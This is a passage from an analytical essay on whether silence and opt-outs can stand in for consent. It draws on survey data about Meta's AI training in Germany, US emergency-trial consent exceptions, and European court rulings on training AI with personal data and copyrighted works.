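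In the opt-in group, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% among those who had to choose. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can't explain much of the difference. A more plausible explanation is that people took the default as a recommendation, though some may just have clicked past the question.

This result supports relying on silence more than it first appears to. When people had to choose, 21% refused to donate, and when they had to opt out, 18% did. With only about fifty people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Silence in the opt-out group seems to have meant roughly the same thing as agreement.

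But everyone in that group saw the question and could refuse on the spot. Outside the experiment, Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found that 12% of people counted as willing donors in Germany, which had an opt-in system, and 99.98% in Austria, which had an opt-out system. Austrians and Germans probably don't differ that much in their wishes about organ donation. Only one person in 5,000 had opted out in Austria, compared with nearly one in five in the experiment.

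Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, so the apps can't count silence as a yes. Before that, people could limit tracking only if they found a switch in the phone's settings. Estimates of how many agree vary widely between analytics firms, but large numbers of people refuse when asked, and many of them would probably never have looked for the switch. The prompt's wording influences the answer by making tracking sound unattractive, but the people who refuse have at least seen the question.

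### What Meta's German users wanted

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to start training AI on the public data of its adult European users on 27 May 2025. Users could object through a form before or after that date, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). A German court refused to block the plan on 23 May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported.

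In June the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 German users of Meta's services for the privacy campaign group noyb (2025). It found that 73% had heard of Meta's plans, but only 40% of Instagram users recalled the notification in the app and 39% of Facebook users recalled the email. Among people over 60, 48% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30. noyb blames the low recall on a notification tucked away in a menu and an email subject line that it thinks Meta designed for people to ignore.

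Asked whether they wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, 7% said yes. According to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), 66% said no. The remaining 27% didn't care either way. (By coincidence, 27% is also the share who hadn't heard of the plans.)

noyb had a stake in these answers. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, for which it floated damages of €137 billion. It is also loose with its arithmetic. It says that more than 68 million people in the EU never heard of the change, which takes the result for Germany and applies it to Meta's 274 million EU users, and even then 27% would be 74 million. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members may differ from other users, and they had no reason to think hard about what they would lose if Meta did without their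 posts. A question that mentioned better AI tools in German might have got a friendlier answer.

Even with these caveats, 66% is far higher than any opt-out rate discussed so far. If the real figure were half that, a third of Meta's German users would still object.

### How many of the silent object

The survey makes it possible to work out roughly what silence would have told Meta. Call the share of users who object *w*, and the chance that an objector registers the objection *q*. Then the share of all users who opt out is *wq*, and the share who stay silent is 1 − *wq*. The silent group includes the objectors who didn't register, who are *w*(1 − *q*) of all users. So among the silent, the share who object is

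*w*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *wq*).

Suppose *w* is 0.66, as in the noyb survey, and one objector in ten fills in the form. Out of 1,000 users, 660 object and 66 of them opt out. Of the 934 who don't opt out, 594 object. Meta could truthfully announce that over 93% of its users had not opted out, even though 64% of those users didn't want their data used.

The table shows what happens at other values of *q*.

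| Chance that an objector opts out (*q*) | Share of all users who opt out | Share of silent users who object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 54% |
| 0.73 | 48% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 16% |

Two of these values come from the survey. If only the objectors who remembered Meta's notice had opted out, and all of them had, *q* would be about 0.4. If every objector who had heard of the plans from any source had opted out, *q* would be 0.73. Both values are generous, because they assume that no objector who knew about the plans put off the form or gave up on it. Nearly half of all objectors would have to opt out before objectors were a minority of the people who did not opt out.

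The calculation assumes that the survey answers reflect people's real views and that the people surveyed resemble those Meta notified. Deriving 0.4 and 0.73 from the survey also requires assuming that objectors were as likely as other users to have heard. They may well have been more likely, since people who care about privacy tend to follow news about it. The formula also assumes that only objectors opt out, which the English patient survey suggests isn't quite true. Correcting for that would make the result slightly worse for Meta, because if some contented users have left, objectors make up a larger share of those who remain.

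When *q* is low, silence is weak evidence whatever value of *w* one chooses. A reader who thinks noyb's survey is worthless could set *w* at 0.3. If one objector in ten opts out, 28% of silent users object. Before Meta sent any notices, the estimate would have been 30%, so users' silence lowers it by only 2 percentage points.

A company that knows only its opt-out rate has the same problem. It would see a rate of 5% if 5% of users objected and all of them opted out, or if 66% objected and about one in thirteen of them opted out. The opt-out rate sets a rough minimum for how many people object, but not a maximum.

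### People who don't bother

A defender of opt-outs can reply that people who don't bother to object probably don't mind very much. Filling in a form takes a few minutes, while saying no in a survey takes almost no effort. If someone won't fill in the form, perhaps the company needn't worry about them.

In the May 2026 survey of UK adults, a third remembered news stories about Palantir, and 41% of those people said the stories made them more likely to opt out of sharing patient data, or to stay opted out. That is about 13% of all adults. Over four months in the middle of that year, opt-outs rose by the 0.1% of the population that Frith described. Even if many of the 13% had already opted out, or wrongly thought they had, a lot of people seem to have told a pollster they might opt out and then not done so.

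Not everyone who objects but doesn't opt out is a victim. Most people have dozens of mild objections they will never act on, and a mild objection is weaker grounds for complaint than a strong one. Where the stakes are small and refusing is really easy, a company can fairly give less weight to the objections of people who knew they could refuse and didn't.

This reply covers only people who knew they could opt out. In the example where one objector in ten opts out, 594 of every 1,000 users object but stay silent. If only the 40% who remembered Meta's notice knew they could opt out, 396 of those 594 had no decision to make, and the reply applies to the other 198, or a third. If everyone who had heard of the plans from any source knew, it applies to 416, or 70%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since someone can read in a newspaper that Meta is training AI without learning that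 there is an opt-out form.

Some of the people who did know will have stayed silent for reasons other than indifference. They may have thought the form was useless or that Meta already had their data, or they may have meant to fill it in later. Most people eligible for money in the FTC's consumer settlements didn't claim it, so it isn't surprising that people also fail to register objections.

Even when people don't mind much, their silence is at most a reason to think that going ahead did them little harm, and it doesn't mean they agreed.

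### When a low rate means something

Silence is good evidence only when a company can show that *q* is high. Suppose 5% of users opt out of a plan, and the company has established that nine in ten objectors would do so. Then only about 5.6% of users object, including fewer than 1 in 100 of those who stayed silent. The company could say with some confidence that its users accept the plan, though it couldn't say so of any particular user.

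A high claim rate, like the one in *Bartz*, is one possible sign that *q* is high, since an author who can manage a claim form can probably manage an opt-out form. But claimants get paid and objectors usually don't, so a claim rate may overstate how many objectors would opt out. It can also understate that number, since a person who ignores an $8 refund might still act quickly to keep family photographs out of an AI model. A developer that offers its users nothing to claim will have no claim rate to use as evidence.

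The company could measure *q* more directly by surveying randomly chosen users. It would ask them to choose yes or no, with neither answer selected in advance, and then check how many of those who said no had already opted out. If 300 people said no and 30 of them had used the opt-out form, *q* would be about 0.1. The company would also need answers from people who don't normally respond to surveys, because those who do may also be more likely to fill in an opt-out form.

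## Emergency medical trials that use public disclosure when consent is impossible

A company can ask some of its silent users what they think, but doctors testing a treatment for cardiac arrest can't ask their patients, who are unconscious and may die within minutes. Since 1996 a US rule, the exception from informed consent, has let researchers enrol such patients without consent if they first announce the trial to the public and meet many other conditions. Researchers have since checked how many enrolled patients had heard the announcements.

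### No time to ask

Until 1993, American emergency researchers could use "deferred consent", treating patients first and asking them or their families later. Regulators then stopped accepting it, and much of the research came to a halt. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a new rule so that the research could resume. The agency explained in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) that approval given afterwards isn't consent, because the patient had no chance to prevent the treatment. Sixteen of the roughly 90 public comments opposed the rule, and some of them mentioned Nazi Germany.

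The US regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR) covers only patients whose lives are in danger and for whom the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. It applies only if the patient is too ill to decide, the treatment has to start before researchers could get consent from someone with legal authority to decide for the patient, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify beforehand who is likely to need the treatment.

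Under this last requirement, if researchers can identify the people concerned in advance, they must treat silence as refusal. For example, when an operation sometimes causes a dangerous complication, the hospital knows who is about to have the operation and can ask them beforehand. The FDA wrote that only patients who agreed may then join the trial, which excludes those who never decided as well as those who refused.

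Taking part must also offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other evidence, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and the usual treatment. A trial helps future patients too, but the FDA wrote that this was "not the basis for the exception". If researchers could get sound results without undue delay from patients who can consent, or whose legal representatives can consent for them, they must enroll those patients instead.

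Even in an emergency, researchers must work out how long the treatment remains useful and spend part of that time looking for the patient's legal representative, who can consent. If they can't find one, they try to reach another family member, who can object. Afterwards, they must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as feasible. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* describes a pilot trial of oestrogen for severe injuries in which researchers told 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives, after six and a half days on average. The other three patients had died; one was unidentified and two had no known contact. Patients can leave a trial without penalty, but they can't withdraw data already collected, because the FDA needs complete results to judge whether a treatment is safe.

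An ethics board (in US law, an institutional review board), rather than the researchers, decides whether a trial meets these conditions, and a doctor who has no other part in the trial must agree. The FDA must authorise the trial in writing, and an independent committee monitors the data. If a board rejects a trial, the sponsor has to tell the FDA and any other board considering much the same trial, which makes it harder for the sponsor to keep applying until it finds a lenient board.

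### Town halls and Facebook advertisements

FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) distinguishes between the two safeguards that involve the public, consultation and disclosure. Consultation is a two-way discussion, usually with fairly few people, before the ethics board decides. Researchers should talk to people who live near the hospital and to those most likely to end up in the trial, who might be teenage boys if the study is about car-crash injuries. If people object, the board can require changes, exclude a particular group or refuse to let the trial go ahead there. Disclosure is one-way communication to as many people as possible. Researchers publish the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts, and its results after it ends.

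The FDA doesn't regard public disclosure or community consultation as consent, and says that consultation "cannot substitute for individual consent". It doesn't require trials to offer an opt-out, though some provide a bracelet that paramedics can check for. It also warns ethics boards that low attendance at a meeting doesn't necessarily mean that nobody objects, and suggests that they may need to make more effort to reach people. Similarly, a low opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean that the people affected by a company's AI don't object, and the company may need to do more to reach them.

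A recent example is the RSI trial, which compared the sedatives ketamine and etomidate in 2,365 critically ill adults who urgently needed a breathing tube. Doctors already used both drugs routinely, so taking part added little or no risk. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers held nine town halls, which drew 156 people, and nine smaller sessions, which drew 82. They used comments from the smaller sessions to revise documents and to train the staff who would talk to families, but didn't count the changes.

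Staff also surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms, and 92% either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. This is reassuring, but the figure combines people who approved with people who didn't mind.

The six hospitals disclosed the trial mainly through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which had 1.21 million views and cost $8,291. Including staff time, disclosure cost about $30,000 and consultation about $83,000. Together, they cost $18,822 per hospital, or about $48 per enrolled patient, excluding the coordinating centre's work. Earlier trials had reported totals of $50,000 to $60,000 per hospital.

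### Twelve families

Five of the six hospitals in the RSI trial reported clicks on the advertisements, which totaled 10,514 from 757,771 views, or about 1.4%. One hospital accounted for 8,000 of the clicks, and without it the rate was 0.4%. A much larger campaign, for a trauma trial at 52 sites, had a similar result. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, report that it reached 11.8 million people on social media and that its websites had 144,197 views, equal to 1.2% of the number of people reached.

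Counting clicks understates what people learned, because the RSI advertisements themselves mentioned that patients would join without giving consent. But a patient also had to remember the advertisement when they were enrolled. One hospital's advertisements ran for only eight days, and five of the hospitals finished their campaigns by June 2024, while the trial kept enrolling patients until August 2025.

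Surveys of the people enrolled are better evidence of whether disclosure reaches them. In *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure*, Holsti and colleagues studied a trial of treatments for prolonged seizures in children at 15 sites. At least 4,335 patients received information about the trial, and 158 people joined an opt-out list. Doctors enrolled 304 children without consent, and only 12 of their families had heard about the trial through this outreach. The abstract gives this as 5%, but 12 out of 304 is 4%. The 5% would be right if only about 240 families had answered the question.

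If all 158 people on the opt-out list were among the 4,335 who were told about the trial, about 3.6% of those told opted out. At that rate, roughly 11 of the enrolled children would have stayed out of the trial if all the families had heard of it in time.

In the PAMPer trial, which gave plasma to badly bleeding patients in air ambulances, disclosure seems to have worked even less well. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues interviewed 93 patients and relatives in Pittsburgh (*Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, 2020). None remembered hearing of the trial beforehand or had known they could ask for an opt-out bracelet. When told about it, 8.6% said they would have opted out. For these people, *q*, the chance in the earlier calculation that an objector opts out, was zero.

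Some interviewees may have forgotten an advertisement. The interviews took place about three and a half years after enrolment, and 48% didn't recall that they or their relative had been in the trial. But the interviews covered only 70 of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh, and many people declined to take part, so the survey may have missed some of the unhappiest people.

Before they heard the results, 88% of those interviewed agreed with having been enrolled without consent. Approval rose to 95% when they learned that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. Their approval therefore depended partly on a result that nobody knew when they were enrolled, which is another reason not to treat later approval as consent.

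The wider public knows little about these trials either. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) cites an American survey of emergency department patients and visitors. Of those surveyed, 45% thought that consultation and public notice were a reasonable substitute for consent, but only 5% knew of any such research in their own community.

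### Who answers the surveys

Surveys before a trial might at least show what most patients would want. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) combined answers from 42,448 people surveyed for 27 trials and found that approval depended heavily on the question they were asked.

| What people were asked to accept | Share who approved |
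|---|---|
| Holding the trial in their community | 86.5% |
| Being enrolled themselves | 73.0% |
| A family member being enrolled | 68.6% |
| Enrolling people without consent, in principle | 58.4% |

Different groups answered different questions, so the gaps don't prove that individuals contradicted themselves. But a researcher could get a more reassuring number by asking about the community.

Approval also varied with the makeup of the group surveyed. When the share of African Americans in a group was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of approving the principle were about 30% lower. Groups with more men were less willing to be enrolled themselves. These comparisons are between groups, so they can't establish what individual African Americans or men thought. Both were also underrepresented in the surveys. African Americans made up 16.7% of people surveyed in the United States but 29.3%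 of those enrolled there in trials that recorded race. Men were 42.9% of those surveyed and 65.6% of those enrolled. The surveys therefore probably overstate support among the people who end up in the trials.

Even if the survey was representative, trials under the rule probably enrolled some people who would have refused. Of the people asked about being enrolled themselves, 15.7% said no. The trials had enrolled more than 45,000 patients by then, so at that rate about 7,000 of them would have refused.

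The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, warned the FDA that communities that distrust research would have the most people enrolled against their will. The FDA responded in 1996 that waiving consent would be unethical when people would refuse if asked. An ethics board can keep a trial out of a community where most people object, but it can't identify the one in six unconscious patients who would have refused.

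### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Paramedics gave it to badly bleeding patients because ambulances rarely carried blood, but the trial also let doctors keep using it after patients reached hospital, where blood was available. Senator Chuck Grassley called for an investigation into why the FDA had approved this, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA's Emergency Research Regs Will Update "Community Informed Consent"*. Critics argued that the trial no longer met the condition that available treatments be unsatisfactory once patients were in hospital, since blood is the standard treatment for severe bleeding.

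Feldman and colleagues report that the organisers had collected almost 3,000 survey responses from the public. Respondents could say whether they would accept a blood substitute, but most couldn't judge whether the hospital stage met the rule's medical conditions. The ethics boards and the FDA were responsible for judging that. If the critics were right, these reviewers had made a mistake that better publicity wouldn't have fixed.

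### What the announcement contributes

The justification for enrolling patients without consent has to rest mainly on necessity, expected benefit and independent review, because hardly any patients have heard the public announcement. Even without its advertisements, the RSI trial would have given each patient one of two ordinary drugs, at a moment when somebody had to choose one and nobody could ask the patient. If a trial had advertisements but no ethics board or any reason to think that a treatment might help, doctors would be experimenting on unconscious people with only public notice to justify it.

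The best defence of disclosure is that it makes researchers accountable. The FDA expected public scrutiny to help prevent abuse of the rule. An announcement can serve this purpose without reaching the patients, and it may be enough for one journalist or sceptical doctor to read it. Researchers may also drop a plan they would be embarrassed to explain in public, although Lecouturier and colleagues describe this deterrent effect of consultation as an assumed benefit.

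There is at least one good example of such scrutiny. Sponsors must send the FDA copies of their disclosures for a public file, and many include their survey data. Feldman and colleagues used this file to discover that researchers had surveyed too few African Americans and men. But they had to request the full file in person, it ran to nearly 16,000 pages, and 14 of the 41 trials in it had submitted no survey data. The discovery also came too late for most of the affected patients. This kind of answerability mostly protects later patients, and only if an ethics board or the FDA acts on what outsiders find.

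### The same conditions for an AI developer

An AI developer that announces a plan and then goes ahead does one of the things the rule requires. The table compares the rule's other requirements with decisions to train a model on people's posts and web pages and decisions to release a model.

| Condition for an emergency trial | Training a model | Releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in danger, existing treatments unsatisfactory | No | Rarely, except for some medical tools |
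| No time to ask | No, the developer sets the date | No, the developer sets the date |
| No way to identify people beforehand | Not for account holders; often for authors of scraped pages | Not for users; mostly for bystanders |
| Direct benefit to the people included | Weak | Likely for many users, doubtful for people the model judges |
| Impracticable with consenting people alone | Disputed | Not for early testing, which can use volunteers |
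| Approval by an independent board and a regulator | The developer normally decides | The developer normally decides, within the law |
| Consultation before the decision | Possible, but uncommon | Possible, but uncommon |
| Disclosure before and after | Possible, often partial | Possible, often partial |
| Independent monitoring | Possible | Possible |
| Telling each person as soon as feasible, with a right to leave | Possible for account holders, but leaving may not undo the training | Possible for users, seldom for others |

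The biggest difference is that AI developers face no emergency. Their deadlines usually come from their own plans and their competitors, whereas a trial's deadline comes from the patient's condition. If a developer put off training for two months to write to its users, the wait would harm none of them. The FDA refused to base the exception on benefits to society, even for trials of life-saving drugs. That reasoning would also rule out a developer's argument that better models will save lives by speeding up medical research, which could be true but is a benefit to society.

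A developer has a better case for relying on disclosure when it can't find the people concerned, as with an anonymous web page. But the rule also requires that they be unable to answer and that there be no time to look for someone to answer for them. The author of an old blog may be hard to trace, but could probably answer if found. Under the FDA's reasoning about planned operations, the developer would have to treat silence from account holders as a refusal, because it can identify them.

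Direct benefit is also hard to establish for AI training. A patient has to be in the trial to have a chance of getting the new drug before approval. A photographer can use an image generator whether or not it was trained on their photographs, so being included gives them almost no extra benefit.

Developers have a more serious argument on practicability. The FDA accepts that a trial may need the exception if relying on consenting patients would bias the results. Training a model only on the work of people who opted in might similarly leave it with little information about some languages or communities. But developers usually judge this for themselves, while the rule requires researchers to persuade an ethics board.

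Developers could copy several of the other safeguards. Consultation and disclosure for the whole RSI trial cost about $113,000, plus the coordinating centre's work, which a large AI company could easily afford. The company could also let an outside board stop a training run, or pay independent experts to monitor a model after release. These safeguards would improve the decision, but they wouldn't make it necessary to proceed without consent, which is the rule's starting condition.

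Some AI systems come close to meeting all the conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to test software that chooses treatments for unconscious stroke patients. The patients can't consent, there is no time to find their families, and the trial may benefit the patients directly. If the software counts as an experimental medical device, the rule itself might cover the trial.

The FDA allows less consultation when doctors already know a good deal about a treatment. The RSI trial relied on this, but it still had to meet every condition in the rule, including necessity, direct benefit and outside approval, even though its two drugs were already in everyday use. A developer could object that conditions meant for life-threatening emergencies are far too strict for copying a blog post, which is nothing like giving somebody an experimental drug. Rather than seek an exception, it might argue that a low-risk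 plan doesn't need anyone's consent, but it would have to defend that claim on its merits, and having announced the plan wouldn't help.

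## Training AI on the work and data of people who were not asked

European data protection law partly supports a developer that thinks its plan is too low-risk to need anyone's consent. The GDPR lets companies train AI on people's data without asking them if the companies can justify it in another way. Telling people about the training and letting them object helps to justify it. In 2025, Meta successfully defended training on the public posts of its adult European users in a German court, partly on this basis.

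### Legitimate interest

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. AI developers usually rely on another, legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if it meets three tests. First, the company must have a lawful interest and state it clearly. Second, it must need the data to pursue that interest, so a developer that could do just as well with synthetic data fails this test. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

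The company also has to tell people what it is doing. If it wants to use data it collected from them for something new, it must tell them before it starts. If it got the data elsewhere, for example by scraping websites, it normally has at most a month to tell them.

Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception to this second duty when contacting people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company must then protect those people's interests in other ways, which include making the information public. The regulation's main examples are archives, research and statistics. An accompanying note lists the number of people, the age of the data and the company's safeguards as factors to consider.

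This is the closest the GDPR comes to letting public disclosure replace something a company owes to each person, and it resembles Jackson's rule for beneficiaries whom the bank couldn't find. But it replaces only the individual notice, so the developer still needs a legal ground for using the data, and posting a notice online doesn't provide one. A social network can't use the exception to avoid notifying its own account holders, because it got their posts directly from them. It is also odd to count the number of people in the company's favour, since a developer that scrapes ten million people's pages has a better excuse for not notifying them individually than one that scrapes a thousand.

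People can object at any time to a use of their data based on legitimate interest, and the company must tell them about this right separately from other information. But they have to give reasons arising from their own situation, and the company may carry on if it has compelling grounds. Direct marketing is the only use they can object to without giving reasons.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how these rules apply to AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training. Notice then matters because it affects what people could reasonably expect. People can hardly expect training they have never heard of, but the Board said that meeting the legal duty to inform them isn't enough to show that they expected it. A mention in a privacy policy isn't necessarily enough either.

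The Board treats an opt-out as a way of reducing the effect on people, which can tip the balance towards the company. It suggests that companies let people opt out before training begins, without giving reasons, and leave a reasonable gap between collecting the data and using them. It also suggests giving more notice than the law requires, for example through media campaigns and graphics. Measures that the law already requires do not count in the company's favour when the Board weighs that balance.

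On this view, an opt-out is more like the fences in Scanlon's hazardous waste example than a vote. It helps the people who mind most, without the company having to claim that everyone else agreed. Hense and Wagner (2025) point out in *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“* that the opinion still leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They wrote this expert report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, and their law firm represented both groups that took Meta to court.

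### Six weeks to object

Meta emailed its European users in June 2024 to say that its privacy policy would change on the 26th. The German law professor Pesch calls the email cryptic in *AI hot mess*. Readers had to follow its links through a confusing set of documents to learn that Meta planned to use their content for "AI technology". The form for objecting was so hard to find that news outlets published step-by-step guides to it. The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Meta postponed its plan when the Irish regulator asked it to.

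On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that on 27 May it would begin training AI on content adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram, and on people's exchanges with its chatbot. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), a law firm's briefing that welcomes the ruling, Meta had worked with regulators during the pause on the right to object and on removing identifying details. The objection form became easier to complete. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner explained that users could leave the box for reasons empty and that the objection took effect once Meta confirmed it. This was more than the GDPR requires. Regulators and campaigners had won these changes for all users, who could hardly have won them by objecting individually.

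A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the next day.

The judges found that Meta had a real and clearly stated interest in developing an AI assistant. They also accepted that it had looked at alternatives, such as synthetic data, and found none as suitable, Taylor Wessing reports. In weighing Meta's interest against users' interests, they relied on the posts already being public. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, though it left faces in photographs visible. People could object before training started, and the court thought that an average user could manage the form and that six weeks was long enough to decide. Six weeks is more than the Federal Judicial Center's minimum for class actions but less than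 it prefers.

The court also held that anyone posting after 26 June 2024 could expect Meta to use the post for AI, because Meta had told users by then. But Meta planned to use everything public on a profile, however old. For older posts, the decision has to rest on the court's other reasons, mainly that the posts were public and that people could object. The objection form was easy to use, but it helped only people who knew about it. In noyb's survey a few weeks after the decision, only about four in ten users remembered Meta's notices.

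The court relied even more on silence for sensitive information. The GDPR generally forbids companies to use data about things like health, religion or sexuality. One exception covers facts that people have plainly made public themselves, and the judges applied it to users' own public posts. When somebody else has posted the information, they held that the ban takes effect only after the person concerned asks for the information to be removed. So if a man mentions his sister's depression in a public comment, she has to discover the comment, learn about the training and complain before the ban protects her. The judges weren't sure about this, and indicated that they would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

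The consumer organisation also relied on a law that does require consent. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services unless users agree, and Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training data. The court decided the ban covers only the deliberate linking of one person's data across services. Pesch spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one from the claimant's side and one independent observer. Both recalled the judges saying that Meta's plan clearly broke this rule. They also said the court had suggested waiting two or three months, or starting with one platform, and that Meta had refused.

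### The ruling's critics and a second case

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the ruling "unbelievable". Pesch complains that the court hardly examined the risks. It never mentioned that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model, although researchers have extracted personal details from models of this kind. Pesch also argues that the court gave too much weight to informal statements from a Meta manager and to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing.

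Some of these faults come from the urgent procedure, in which judges decide quickly on limited evidence. A full trial could correct them, but Hense and Wagner noted in December 2025 that nobody had started one. Hamburg's regulator had told the Cologne judges that it would take its own emergency action against Meta. It dropped the plan after the ruling, for the sake of a consistent European position.

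A Dutch foundation called SOMI then sought an emergency order from a court in Schleswig, a month after training had begun. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the request as not urgent, because SOMI had known about Meta's plans since the April announcement and had waited too long. Public disclosure here weakened the position of the people it was supposed to inform, because anyone who wanted an emergency order had to act soon after the announcement, though some details of the training came out only at the Cologne hearing.

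The Schleswig judges were more sceptical of Meta than those in Cologne. They indicated that Meta may well have broken the rule on sensitive data, and remarked that people without accounts had no realistic chance of learning about the training and objecting. They did not rule on either point, because they had already dismissed the case for other reasons, but their remarks show how unsettled the law is.

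### What an objection doesn't reach

The Cologne ruling rested partly on people's ability to object. How much they gained by objecting depended on where the data were and when they acted.

| Material | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Their own public posts, before training | Object through the form |
| Their own public posts, after training | Keep them out of later training only |
| A photograph of them on a friend's account | Ask the friend to object or remove it |
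| A post about them by an institution | Ask the institution to delete it; nobody can object |

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner points out that training can't be undone, so an objection made in July 2025 does nothing about training that took place in June. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) accused Meta of turning a right to object at any time into a right with a deadline. Strictly speaking, this is wrong, since the form stayed open after 27 May, but only users who objected by then could keep their posts out of training entirely.

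An objection has even less effect after a model is openly released, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded. That would be true even if somebody invented an efficient way to remove one person's data. Hense and Wagner also describe how a company could strip the names from its training data and then tell objectors that it can no longer identify their data. They suggest requiring companies to keep records that link objections to the original data.

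How much this matters depends on what the model learned. A thousand comments about football, mixed in with everyone else's, probably make no difference to the person who wrote them. It is more serious if the model can repeat someone's telephone number, or states as fact that they have a criminal record when they don't. But people have to decide whether to object before anyone knows which of these will happen.

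People who appear in other people's posts are worse off. The Norwegian Consumer Council gives the example of a child in a picture on somebody else's account, and says that such people have no way to opt out. Meta does have a separate form for people without accounts, but it asks for more information and supporting documents, and someone would first have to suspect that Meta was using something about them. Having an account doesn't solve the problem, because a user's objection covers only what that user has posted.

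Private conversations can also end up in the training data. As of September 2025, Meta said on its objection page that it didn't use private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. Any participant can do this, and the others may never find out.

It would be hard to build a good opt-out for people who appear in other people's posts. To keep a woman's image out of the training when she appears in her cousins' wedding photographs, Meta would have to recognise her face in all of them, and she might object to that more than to the training. This suggests that an opt-out is the wrong tool for pictures of third parties, but it isn't a reason to include her.

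### Reserving a photograph

EU copyright law more openly treats silence as permission. A 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For works on the internet, the owner has to do this in a form that machines can read. Many websites use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should not visit. Research organisations may copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

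An author who does nothing is therefore included, which reverses the usual rule that Judge Chin defended in the Google Books case. Google sought its licence through a private settlement, whereas elected legislators adopted the European rule, which gives the rule better authority than any company's announcement. Its adoption doesn't mean that authors agreed, and few of them can have had image generators or chatbots in mind in 2019.

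The photographer Robert Kneschke tested the rule by suing LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for training AI on images. LAION had copied one of his photographs from a picture agency whose terms of use forbade automated copying. A Hamburg court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research. The court also suggested in passing that a ban written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software can now understand it. DLA Piper's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION* (2025) reports that Kneschke lost his appeal on 10 December 2025. The appeal court was more doubtful that software could have understood the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

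If machine-readable means something like robots.txt, the right to reserve a work mostly belongs to whoever runs the website. Hense and Wagner point out that people who post on Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn can't edit those sites' files, so only the platform can reserve their posts. A photographer whose picture is with an agency and on ten clients' websites would need all of them to cooperate. The work of anyone who stopped maintaining a site in 2015 is included by default, although they made no decision about AI.

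Rightsholders who stay silent don't lose every claim against a developer. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that the mining exception doesn't cover song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. The same year, a Hungarian court hearing a publisher's case against Google asked the EU's Court of Justice how the exception applies to training a chatbot. That court's answers bind national judges across the EU, whereas the Hamburg and Munich rulings don't bind judges in other countries.

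### Can an author use a summary of the training data?

Reserving rights against AI training is more useful when copyright owners can find out whether developers respect the reservation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of what they trained on, partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they trained on licensed material or their own users' data. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

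If a newspaper with a large website finds its domain on the list and had reserved the rights to its articles, it has good grounds to write to the developer or consult a lawyer. It could also tighten its reservation to protect future articles.

An individual author would learn much less. A small blog may well fall outside the top 10%, so its absence from the list doesn't show that the developer didn't use it. The list may name a big platform, but a novelist who posted three short stories there can't tell whether the developer copied them. The searchable list in *Bartz* named individual books and let owners claim money, while the summary names only sources and gives owners no way to claim. The summary also comes out with the model, after training is over, so an author who recognises a source can sue or prepare for the next model but can't keep their work out of this one.

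### Consent in India and advertisements in Italy

Unlike the GDPR, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground like legitimate interest, so a company needs consent unless its purpose is on a list of permitted uses. But the Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so it would not protect most of the posts in the Cologne case, whose owners at least got an opt-out under European law. India's consent rule gives more protection to private material, such as conversations with a chatbot.

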